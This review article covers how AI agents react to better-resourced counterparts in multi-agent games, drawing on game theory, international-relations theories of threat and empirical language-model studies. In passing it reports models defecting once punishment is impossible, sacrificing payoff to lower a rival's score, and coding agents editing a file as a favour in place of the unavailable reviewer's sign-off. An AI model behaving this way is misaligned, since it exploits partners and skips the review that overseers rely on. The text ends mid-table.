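# How AI agents respond to better-resourced agents: perceived threat and its effect on cooperation

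## Agents, resources and cooperation

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and takes actions in it to reach a goal. When several agents share a setting, one often has more money, a larger right to draw on a common stock, a stronger army in a simulated war, better information, or a more capable underlying model than the others. This difference is a resource gap. The agents with less may carry on as before, or they may treat the better-resourced agent as a danger and stop cooperating, attack it, give in to it or look for allies. Threat perception, the judgment that another agent is both able and likely to do harm, links the gap to the response.

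Economists have long studied bargaining between unequal parties, and scholars of international relations have debated for decades why states fear strong neighbours. Researchers have recently begun to study software in this role too. Companies now use language models to negotiate contracts, buy supplies and settle disputes for people, as Affonso points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), and those models will meet counterparts with more money or better models. Cooperation here means acting for a joint gain when another action would benefit the agent more at the others' expense, or would be safer for it.

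### Two kinds of agent

In a language-model agent, a large language model (a system trained on a large amount of text to continue text) repeatedly chooses an action in response to a written description of a situation. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model from the memory, planning, tools and action modules that engineers build around it. They compare its role to that of the brain in human action, which makes behaviour possible but does not determine it. Memory alone can greatly affect how an agent behaves. In one social dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% of the time when shown eighty, while Gemma-3-12B stayed at about 100% throughout.

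A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts with no knowledge of the game. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts to favor the actions that were rewarded well, often over many thousands of plays. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such experiments back to the 1990s and concludes from them that agents learning independently in a one-shot dilemma tend to end up defecting. A reinforcement-learning agent's habits come from its reward and its training partners, whereas a language-model agent brings habits from human writing and its developer's later training to a game it may never have played. Researchers can also ask a language-model agent for its reasons, although the reasons it gives may not be what caused its actions.

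A run of a multi-agent simulation is one complete play of the game. The experimenter sets the rules, the number of agents and what each agent starts with. In every round, the program prompts each agent, reads the choices from the replies, applies them together and updates the scores. The run ends after the last round or when a shared resource runs out. Affonso's prompts give the rules and payoffs in words and the record of all earlier rounds, then ask the agent to choose between two options. The options have neutral letters such as J and F, so that a word like "cooperate" cannot influence the model. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), adds a conversation after each round, once the agents can see what the others took.

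Researchers then repeat the run, because a single run may go well or badly by luck. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole game as one observation, because the players all react to the same history, so their choices are not independent.

### Five kinds of resource

An endowment is what an agent holds at the start and can spend. Each of the six players in Huynh and colleagues' game begins with 40 units. A right to act is a permission, such as to harvest first or to set the limit for everyone else. Strength in a fight decides who wins an attack, so it matters only where the rules allow attacks. Information is what an agent gets to see. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player sees how many others cooperated in the last round but never which ones, so a player who knew which ones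 would have an advantage. The last kind of resource is the capability of the underlying model.

Capability is the hardest of these for a counterpart to see. An experimenter can state an endowment in the prompt, but an agent has to infer a capability gap from play unless someone states it. The gap can still lower the weaker agent's score. Tewolde and colleagues scored one-shot games on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Against a mix of opponents, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.14 and the much older GPT-4o averaged −0.13. In some games, GPT-4o worked out which action was better but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

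### Three games

Most of the experiments use some version of three games. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are Affonso's payoffs, with the row agent's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whether the other agent cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a single play, an agent's beliefs about its partner therefore make no difference to its best move. The one-shot game is a poor test for fear because a greedy agent and a frightened one both defect. Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can punish defection in the next round.

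The assurance game, or stag hunt, takes away the temptation. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With illustrative payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, an agent gains nothing by hunting hare if its partner hunts stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 4*p* on average and hunting hare earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so stag is better only when *p* is above two thirds. An agent that wants points would therefore choose hare only if it doubted that its partner would hunt stag. But it may doubt the partner's competence rather than its intentions, so even in this game, refusing to cooperate does not prove that the agent perceives a threat.

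In a common-pool game, agents draw on a shared stock that anyone can use and that collapses if they take too much. GovSim's fishery holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit, and the fishery is finished once the stock drops below 5. For one of five fishers facing a full lake, the first month looks like this:

| | Other four take 10 each | Other four take 20 each |
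|---|---|---|
| **Take 10** | catch 10; next stock 100 | catch 10; next stock 20 |
| **Take 20** | catch 20; next stock 80 | catch 20; stock gone |

A fisher who takes 20 tons while the rest hold back gains 10 tons now and reduces the group's stock next month by 20 tons. If the others are going to take 20 tons anyway, restraint saves very little. Greed and distrust both lead to overfishing, so an experimenter has to tell them apart. The experimenter can also easily make the game unequal, for example by giving one agent the power to set quotas.

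### Measuring cooperation

The simplest measure of cooperation is a choice rate, the share of decisions that are cooperative. Researchers often split it by what the partner did in the previous round, which distinguishes an agent that cooperates with everybody from one that copies its partner's last move.

Common-pool games need more. Piatti and colleagues record how many months the resource lasts, how much each agent harvests in total, and how that total compares with the best sustainable harvest (50 tons a month for twelve months, or 600 for the group). For equality they use one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With *n* agents whose total harvests are $R_1, \dots, R_n$:

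$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i}$$

Five agents with 24 tons each have an equality score of 1. If one takes 60 tons and the other four take 15 each, the total is still 120 tons, but the equality score drops to 0.70.

No single number is enough to measure cooperation. In the 2024 tests, groups of Llama-3-70B agents emptied the resource in the first month but still scored about 91% on equality, because they had taken fairly even amounts. More cooperation is also not always better for the group. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, a disaster strikes unless half the players contribute, and each contributor beyond that half gives something up without benefiting anyone. Studies can also use the same name for different measures. Piatti and colleagues define the survival rate as the share of runs that last all twelve months, while *Theory of Scene* (2026), which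 uses nearly the same rules without the conversation, reports survival as the percentage of the twelve rounds completed. A group that always collapsed after six months would score 0 on the first measure and 50 on the second.

### How language models cooperate among equals

To measure the effect of inequality, researchers need to know how the same models behave without it. Similarly, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only symmetric games, because asymmetric games confound the decision whether to cooperate with differences in power or information.

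The baseline rate of cooperation depends heavily on the prompt. When Tewolde and colleagues instructed six models to maximise their own points in one-shot dilemmas, all the recent models defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the games. Contracts and mediators raised cooperation considerably. Cobben and colleagues instead wrote the games as stories about matters such as limits on autonomous weapons. Across 15 models, each playing a copy of itself, the pair reached the best joint outcome in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached it 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Introducing a resource gap through a vivid story about a menacing rival therefore changes both the resources and the framing.

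Affonso measured cooperation rates for 25 models in ten-round games, ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate roughly 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The spread among models is real, but its exact size is uncertain because the frontier models played only scripted opponents, once per condition, while the cheaper models also played each other. How models responded to a partner's move is more informative than their overall rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and under 5% after a partner defected, whereas GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case. Gemini 3 Pro kept cooperation above 54% through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten, when no one could punish it any more. A model's cooperation rate also doesn't carry over to its successor. The rate rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of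 Google's Flash models and fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models.

A partner's conduct can affect cooperation more than the choice of model does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), mean cooperation was 56.7 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 54.4 for GPT 5.2 and 52.3 for Gemini 3, and these differences were small compared with the effect of the partner's strategy. Human behaviour is an unreliable guide to how models cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, while Phi's cooperation rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing partners.

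Agents can struggle to manage shared resources even when none is stronger than the others, and scarcity can undermine their cooperation. In 2024 the best model in GovSim, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full year in 53% of runs. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own rules for a shared fishery. This raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no benefit when there were too few to feed everyone.

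The share of selfish agents in a group can also affect how well the group does. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three dilemmas under either a collective or a selfish instruction, and then to turn each strategy into code. This produced 9,216 fixed programs, which the researchers could run in groups of up to 256 without calling the model every round. Welfare fell for all three models as the selfish share grew, though at different points. In a public-goods game, where contributions grow and everyone shares the proceeds, Claude and GPT groups collapsed when about 40% of the strategies were collective, while Gemini groups did tolerably well even when all were selfish.

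The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of whoever earned more. The table gives welfare at the end, as a percentage of the range from the worst possible total to the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in the larger groups in all three games. The figures are not forecasts, because the stylised users care only about payoff and the programs cannot talk to or recognise one another. But they do show that equal agents can lose most of the available welfare through group size and imitation alone. An experiment that enlarges a group by adding a rich agent therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of that agent's wealth from the effect of group size.

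### Noticing, judging, acting

A resource gap reduces cooperation through fear only if an agent notices the gap, judges it threatening, and acts on that judgment. An agent may miss the gap, notice it without judging it threatening, or judge it threatening and still cooperate.

Huynh and colleagues found such a failure in a game where all players had equal resources. Six players pay into a pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses a target of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with a probability that the experimenters vary. The group does best if nobody pays when that probability is below one half, and if it just meets the target when the probability is above one half. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five paid even at zero risk, when paying achieved nothing. In separate questions, whose answers never entered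 the game, several models correctly said which strategy was worth more and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the payments would have wrongly concluded that these agents were responding sensibly to danger.

Evidence that an agent has noticed a resource gap can be its correct report of who has more, preferably in answer to a side question, or a change in its behaviour when the experimenter reveals the gap and alters nothing else. Evidence that it has judged the threat must include an estimate, made before it acts, of what harm the richer agent could do to it and how likely that harm is. The agent's written reasoning can help but needs careful interpretation. Cobben and colleagues used a second model to sort such reasoning into categories, and its labels agreed well with those of two human experts, but this establishes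 what the text contains, not what produced the agent's choice. Evidence of how the agent acts is the easiest to get, because the simulation logs every harvest, attack and alliance, and these can be compared with the same model's actions among agents with equal resources.

Showing that perceived threat makes AI agents cooperate less with richer agents requires an experiment that changes the threat directly. The experimenter could leave the rich agent its wealth but remove its power to harm anyone. If cooperation recovers, fear probably caused the drop. If it stays low, something else is the cause, perhaps envy or imitation of how people in stories treat the rich.

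## When a resource advantage is dangerous

Having more than another agent is different from being able to harm it, and being able to harm it is different from wanting to. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer, who was trying to explain why arms build-ups and tension between states feed each other, combined ability and intent in one formula:

$$\text{perceived threat} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

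Singer multiplied estimated capability by estimated intent, so an agent perceives no threat if it puts either at zero, as with a heavily armed ally or a hostile neighbour that has no means of attack. The agent makes both estimates itself and can get either wrong.

In the formula, let capability be the harm another agent could do and intent the chance that it will do it. If a rich neighbour could take 20 units from an agent but has only a 5% chance of trying, the expected loss is 1 unit. If a poorer neighbour could take only 4 units but has a 50% chance of trying, the expected loss is 2 units, so the poorer neighbour is the bigger threat. Robert Jervis thought about deterrence in the same terms in *Deterrence and Perception*, and pointed out that it can misfire when two sides have different beliefs about either the harm or the chance.

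The two factors aren't really independent, though. An agent that would lose little by attacking has more reason to attack, and others often guess its intent from the weapons it buys. The average loss can also understate the danger. If the agent in the example owns exactly 20 units, it may sensibly worry more about the 5% chance of losing them all than about the likelier loss of 4.

What counts as harm depends on the agent's goals. Jervis's example is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale rabbit who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is at home. A reinforcement-learning agent can lose only reward. A language-model agent instructed to maximise its points has no reason to avoid elimination after the last scoring round, but it may still write as if it were afraid, because people in stories would be.

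### Reach and intentions

Walt (1987) argued in *The Origins of Alliances* that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. He thought states ally against threats, whereas traditional balance-of-power theorists expected them to ally against power itself. One of his examples was the Cold War, when the United States and its allies had considerably greater capabilities than the Soviet Union and its allies. This imbalance makes sense if most states feared the Soviet Union more, but it would be odd if states simply allied against the strongest state.

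In a simulation, nearness means whatever the rules let one agent do to another. Two agents may be neighbours on a map, or draw on the same stock, or have permission to attack each other. Three cases show how far total resources can be from danger:

| | Total resources | Can reach the other agent | Means of attack | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rich trading partner** | High | Yes | Some | Peaceful while trade pays |
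| **Rich agent out of reach** | High | No | None it can use | Make no difference |
| **Poor agent with a decisive weapon** | Low | Yes | Very strong | Decide the matter |

Suppose a rich trading partner earns 3 units a round from trade and could seize 20 units in a raid that would end the trade for good. With ten rounds left, trade is worth 30 units, more than the raid. With six rounds left, trade is worth only 18, so the partner gains more by raiding and has become dangerous even though nobody's resources have changed. A partner can also do harm by withholding something. Savickas (2013), in *Influences of Power Asymmetry and Value Similarity on the Perception of Threat*, noted that Hungary got more than 60% of its hydrocarbons from Russia, which gave Russia a hold over Hungary that didn't depend on the Russian army.

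Experimenters can easily give an agent more resources without realizing that it can't use them against the others. In Huynh and colleagues' game, players can only pay into a common pool or keep their money. A player with 400 units instead of 40 could refuse to contribute, as any player could, but it couldn't take anything from the others. If the others cooperated less with this player, realistic threat (danger to safety or material resources) would be a poor explanation.

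Conversely, a poor agent can be dangerous if it has a decisive weapon. If a single use of the weapon would destroy everything the other agent owns, the capability estimate is high and only intent remains to be judged. A researcher who measured the resource gap by counting money would classify the dangerous agent as the weaker one.

### How resources become power

Economists describe the step from resources to power with a contest function. If two agents commit $r_1$ and $r_2$ to a fight, the first wins with probability

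$$p = \frac{r_1^m}{r_1^m + r_2^m}$$

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. The odds are $(r_1/r_2)^m$ to 1, so an agent with 30 units against an opponent's 10 has odds of 3 to 1 when *m* is 1 and 9 to 1 when *m* is 2.

| Value of *m* | Chance that 30 units beat 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

When *m* = 0, each side is equally likely to win a fight, whatever its resources. In many simple games the side with more always wins, which is equivalent to an infinite *m*. Under that rule, an opponent with 11 units is as dangerous to an agent with 10 as an opponent with 30 is. So a threefold resource gap can be much more dangerous in one experiment than in another. An agent can't work out how dangerous the gap is unless it has learned *m* from the prompt or from earlier fights.

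In this function, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two commitments, so 300 units against 100 gives the same odds as 30 against 10. An agent that commits nothing is certain to lose to one that commits anything. Some economists prefer a version with neither property, in which the odds depend on the difference between the commitments.

### The paradox of power

The *r* in the contest function is what an agent commits to the fight, which may be much less than it owns. The economist Jack Hirshleifer based his "paradox of power" on this difference. In his 1991 model, each of two agents divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the contest function divides their combined output between them.

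Suppose a rich agent has 30 units, a poor agent has 10, and *m* is 1. If each puts a third of its resources into fighting, the rich agent commits 10 units and the poor one 3.3. The rest produces a shared pot of 26.7 units, and the poor agent gets a quarter of it, or 6.7. If the poor agent instead puts all 10 of its units into fighting, the pot shrinks to 20 but its share rises to half, so it gets 10. The rich agent cannot do better by changing its own commitment. If it commits 15 units, for example, it gets 60% of a pot of 15, which is 9 units instead of 10. Both agents therefore finish with 10 units.

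This happens because each unit moved from production to fighting shrinks the pot by one unit, whichever agent moves it. Both agents stand to gain and lose the same from fighting, so they commit equal amounts to it, a third of the rich agent's resources and all of the poor agent's.

Once the gap is wider than three to one, the poor agent can no longer match the rich agent's commitment, but it can still do well. With 90 units against 10, the rich agent's best commitment is about 21.6 units, which wins it 68% of the pot. The poor agent gets the other 32%, also about 21.6 units and more than twice what it started with. A higher *m* favours the rich agent. At *m* = 2 with 30 units against 10, the poor agent gets 38% of the pot. That is a larger share than its quarter of the starting resources, but it amounts to only 6.4 units, less than the 10 it started with.

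Hirshleifer's result gives the richer agent a reason to fear the poorer one, but it depends heavily on both agents' output going into a single pot. If the rich agent can protect what it produces, the poor one has much less to fight for. In GovSim's fishery, for example, agents compete for the fish still in the lake, and no one can seize a catch that another has landed.

### Why a known gap need not cause conflict

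Fighting wastes resources, so two agents that both know how a fight is likely to go should prefer to settle. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in 1995. Let the prize be worth 1, let the richer side win with probability 0.75, and let each side use up resources worth 0.1 by fighting. On average the richer side gets 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from a fight and the poorer side gets 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Any split that gives the richer side between 0.65 and 0.85 leaves both better off than fighting, and this range is called the bargaining range.

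| Richer side's chance of winning | Its value for fighting | Poorer side's value for fighting | Richer side's share in the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

The range is 0.2 wide in every row because its width is the sum of the two costs. A larger gap moves the range in the richer side's favour but doesn't shrink it. On this argument, a known advantage affects how much each side gets but doesn't directly affect whether they fight.

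It would be a mistake to conclude that the poorer side has nothing to fear.

If the two sides share the prize equally, the richer side can credibly threaten a fight unless it gets at least 0.65, and the poorer side should give in. This avoids a war, but the poorer side loses at least 0.15. If the richer side already has 0.75, neither side can gain by threatening to fight. The danger comes from a mismatch between how the prize is divided and who would win a fight. A commons with equal quotas and one much stronger user has this mismatch.

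### Where the argument breaks down

Fearon's conclusion holds only if both sides have similar beliefs about the odds. Suppose the richer side puts its chance of winning at 0.75 while the poorer side thinks the fight is even. The richer side wants at least 0.65 and the poorer side at least 0.4. These add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole, so no split can satisfy both. The range of acceptable splits disappears once the disagreement about the odds (0.25 here) is larger than the combined costs of fighting (0.2). The two sides can't always resolve the disagreement by talking, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and an agent with a hidden advantage may lose it by revealing it. The assumption of similar beliefs is especially doubtful when the gap is in the capability of the underlying models, since neither agent can look that up.

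Fighting must also carry a penalty. Without one, the range shrinks to the single point 0.75, and any other division gives one side a reason to fight. The designer of a simulation sets this penalty, sometimes without thinking about it, and a prompt that awards points for victory can even turn it into a reward. An experiment with no penalty for attacking would probably produce a lot of fighting between unequal agents, but it would be hard to attribute that fighting to the inequality.

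The prize must also be divisible. Agents can easily divide fish, but only one agent at a time can hold the right to set everyone's quota. They could still take turns holding it, or the holder could pay the others. Fearon doubted that indivisibility explained many wars, because such side payments are usually possible.

More seriously, the argument treats a guaranteed share and a gamble with the same average payoff as equally good. Suppose the poorer side needs 0.4 of the prize to survive, but every split in the bargaining range gives it 0.35 or less. Every peaceful deal then kills it, while fighting gives it a 25% chance of winning the whole prize. It should fight even though it knows it will probably lose. Scarcity can therefore cause conflict between unequal agents even without a misunderstanding on either side.

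Finally, both sides have to act on the calculation, and Huynh and colleagues found that language models may not. They also have to keep to the deal, which is doubtful if one side will be much stronger later.

### Power and identity in experiments with people

Singer's formula and Walt's list describe what ought to make an agent dangerous. In *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007) used three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States to test whether people actually judge threat this way. They compared two theories from international relations. Realists hold that threat comes from differences in power between groups, while social constructivists hold that a shared identity can reduce threat.

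Both theories got some support. People perceived more threat when their side was militarily weak, and less when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power also depended on identity. Some dependence is expected if people multiply capability by intent, because capability should hardly matter when they see no hostile intent. Shared identity also increased cooperation on economic policy, so the experiments provide evidence about action as well as judgment, though that evidence concerns identity rather than power.

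The same two researchers and a colleague, Müller, ran a follow-up in Germany and Spain in 2012, with Russia as the other side. By Savickas's account, people felt less military threat when Russia seemed to share their values or when their own side had the military advantage, and similar values could make up for a military disadvantage. Dissimilar values also raised perceived economic threat, but the balance of military power had no effect on it, so people apparently didn't treat a military advantage as a danger of every kind.

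Savickas then ran the experiment with 198 people aged 18 to 31 in Hungary. Each read a paragraph that compared Russia's army either with Hungary's alone, which made Russia the stronger side, or with the combined armies of Hungary and its EU allies, which made Russia the weaker side. The paragraph also described Russia's values as similar or dissimilar to Western ones. Participants then rated the military and economic threat from Russia and said whether they supported various kinds of cooperation, including a trade agreement with small gains for Hungary and large ones for Russia. The military comparison had no detectable effect on any of these responses (*p* = 0.77 for all the measures together).

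Savickas suggested that Hungarians found it hard to imagine Russia as the weaker side because their own army was small and they remembered Russia's recent war in Georgia. That may be right, but he doesn't describe asking participants which side they thought was stronger, so his result can't show whether they failed to register the gap or registered it and weren't bothered. He also wrote in his summary that similar values reduce perceived threat, but his results don't support this, because he had dropped both threat ratings from that analysis when their spread differed too much between the groups. Similar values did make people see Russia as closer to the EU and feel more enthusiastic.

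There is also evidence that strength can make people feel more threatened. In survey experiments in China and the United States, participants imagined leading a country whose neighbour was, or might be, developing nuclear weapons. All of them read that a nuclear-armed neighbour would have a 10% chance of attacking. In the Chinese experiment, participants leading a much more powerful country than the neighbour saw more threat than those leading a country of similar power. In the American experiment, they saw more threat than those leading a much weaker country, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The leaders of powerful countries also read that a strike on the neighbour's weapons sites had a 90% chance of success, against 10% or less for the others, so the danger may have seemed larger to them because they could do something about it.

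## Fear of a richer agent told apart from envy, scarcity and deference

An agent that cooperates less with a richer partner may be afraid of it, but there are at least four other possible explanations. The agent may be inequity-averse, meaning that it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce a difference in payoffs. This amounts to envy when the agent is the one behind. Scarcity can also leave an agent with nothing to spare for any partner, rich or poor. The difference in resources may change the payoff of each action, so that refusing to cooperate becomes the agent's best response (the action that earns it the most, given what the other does). Finally, the agent may treat wealth as a kind of rank and defer to the richer partner by leaving it the decisions or the larger share.

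Deference is easy to confuse with submission, in which an agent gives in because it expects a strong agent to harm it otherwise. Deference doesn't depend on an estimate of harm.

### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave inequity aversion a simple formula. For two agents with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the value of an outcome to agent *i* is

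$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

The weight α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more. They also kept β below 1, since an agent with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce its lead.

Suppose an agent with an α of 0.8 can accept a deal that gives it 6 units and its partner 12, or insist on 5 units each. The unequal deal is worth 6 − 0.8 × 6 = 1.2 to it and the equal one is worth 5, so it turns down the larger payoff. Any α above one sixth would lead to the same choice. Nothing in the formula depends on what the richer agent could do later, so the agent would still refuse if its partner could never use the 12 units. An experimenter who saw only the refusal might mistake it for fear.

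An agent that is behind will give up one unit if doing so makes the other agent lose at least (1 + α)/α units. That is 2.25 units when α is 0.8 and 1.25 when α is 4. In the example, the agent gives up 1 unit and its partner loses 7.

Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter, but left them out of the formula because including them would have made games with many players much harder to analyse. The formula therefore treats a hostile rich partner and a friendly one alike, although the hostile one should seem much more threatening.

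### Envy in language models

In *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), eight models chose among four ways to give points to themselves and a rival. Each model could revise its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing the rival's choice. When GPT-5-mini could have had 5 points for itself and 7 for the rival, it chose 4 for itself and 2 for the rival, explaining that the 5 and 7 split would leave it worse off by comparison.

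This choice doesn't quite match the inequity aversion in the formula. The gap is two points in both options, so an agent that disliked being ahead as much as being behind would have taken the 5 points. The formula favours 4 and 2 only if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. A plain preference for winning would explain the choice just as well, and presenting the game as a 100-point evaluation may have encouraged that preference.

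The models also differed a lot. Llama-4-Maverick escalated to options that hurt its rival even when this left it worse off too, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B cooperated consistently. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score, but this came after an aggressive move by the opponent and could have been retaliation.

Other studies differ on how averse models are to inequality. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the two weights for Google's Gemma from an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. It put α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542, whereas in humans α is usually larger. The estimate of α is doubtful, though. An agent with that weight should reject any offer below about 24% of the pot, but Gemma accepted any positive offer, which implies an α of zero. The acceptances are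 probably better evidence than the estimate, and they show little envy.

In *Outraged AI* (2025), by contrast, four models punished unfair splits more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when a split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about level as splits became more unequal. The cost of punishing generally affected them less than it affected people. Fehr and Schmidt's penalty for inequality grows steadily with the gap, so these models seem to have followed something closer to a rule against any unfairness.

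*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite tendency when models proposed allocations. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the equal allocation, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 responses and the other models never did. The models preferred efficient allocations even after the researchers made the inequality much larger. The two results can both be right because Fehr and Schmidt's agent cares only about gaps between itself and others. A model might therefore accept inequality as a planner and still refuse a deal that leaves it behind.

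Inequality can also discourage cooperation when there is no rich agent to fear. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 104 agents under policies that treated some of them unfairly, either by rewarding equal contributions unequally or by making the same task more burdensome for some agents. The agents became less willing to help, and the researchers traced this to perceived unfairness. However, they measured willingness only by the agents' own ratings on a seven-point scale, and they used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

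Envy varies so much with the model and the task that an experimenter can't assume it is absent or that it explains a refusal. They need to measure it in the same model and game as the suspected fear.

### A sudden switch to selfish play

A resource gap can end cooperation by making restraint too expensive. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this in a Cournot game, where players choose quantities and the total determines the price. Each agent picks a quantity $x_i$ to buy. The price per unit equals the total quantity, so each agent's purchases make the good more expensive for everyone. If a unit is worth $b_i$ to agent *i*, its profit in a two-player game is

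$$\pi_i = b_i x_i - x_i (x_1 + x_2)$$

When a unit is worth 15 to both agents and each acts only in its own interest, each buys 5 units and earns 25. If both buy only 3.75 units, each earns about 28.1, although either could then earn 31.6 by buying 5.625. In one game, two Gemini Pro agents started at 5 units and had both come down to 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent jump to 5.625, the other went up to 5, then returned to 3.75 after its opponent cut back sharply.

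Yao and colleagues then widened the gap between the two valuations. The agents kept matching each other's restraint while the gap was small, but they essentially played their best responses when it was large, and the change was sudden. In the researchers' explanation, each agent has a tolerance limit and matches its opponent until the profit it gives up by doing so exceeds that limit.

That lost profit can be calculated. If both agents buy *x* units, an agent with valuation *b* gives up $((b - 3x)/2)^2$ by not playing its best response. Here are the results when both buy 3.75 units:

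| Agent's valuation | Profit from matching | Profit from best response | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 19.1 |

When the agents' valuations change from 15 and 15 to 20 and 10, the richer agent gives up more than five times as much as before by showing restraint, and the poorer one gives up less. With a tolerance limit of 10, for example, the richer agent would abandon restraint first and the poorer one would then adjust, so cooperation would collapse without either agent being afraid.

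Fear of a richer agent is also unlikely here because the agents didn't know each other's valuations. In their written reasoning, they usually assumed that the opponent was like themselves, and a poorer agent could at most have guessed from its opponent's purchases that the opponent was richer. Envy doesn't explain the agents' behavior well either. Yao and colleagues describe the agents' matching of each other's quantities as inequity aversion, but with valuations of 20 and 10, equal quantities give one agent five times the profit of the other.

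The result is only suggestive because the paper omits the number of runs and the size of the gap at which the switch happened. Agents in a companion game were prompted to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, their restraint was partly due to the prompt.

### Scarcity without a richer agent

Agents may also stop helping simply because they are short of something themselves. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), two agents worked on separate coding tasks with no shared reward. One needed a change to a file that only the other could edit. Such changes were supposed to go through a reviewer, who was unavailable, so the file's owner could either make the change as a favour or leave the other agent stuck.

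| Owner's turns per task | Instruction to help | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction to help, owners still completed their own tasks 98% of the time. The last row shows that four turns were also enough for a favour, so owners could still help but had stopped giving it priority. Even with 15 turns, the favours weren't entirely spontaneous, because owners were responding to a request made to them or to one they saw addressed to the reviewer.

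The test used one model, GPT-6-Luna, and neither agent was richer. But it shows how easily an experimenter studying inequality could mistake the effect of scarcity for a reaction to a partner's wealth. If the poorer agent is given fewer turns and then stops helping its richer partner, the short budget alone could explain the whole drop in help.

Scarcity doesn't always reduce cooperation, however. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack, and varied the amount of food each needed per turn to stay alive. The last column is calculated from the other two results:

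| Food needed per turn | Completed trades | Length of game in turns | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 and 12 (two runs) | 60 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
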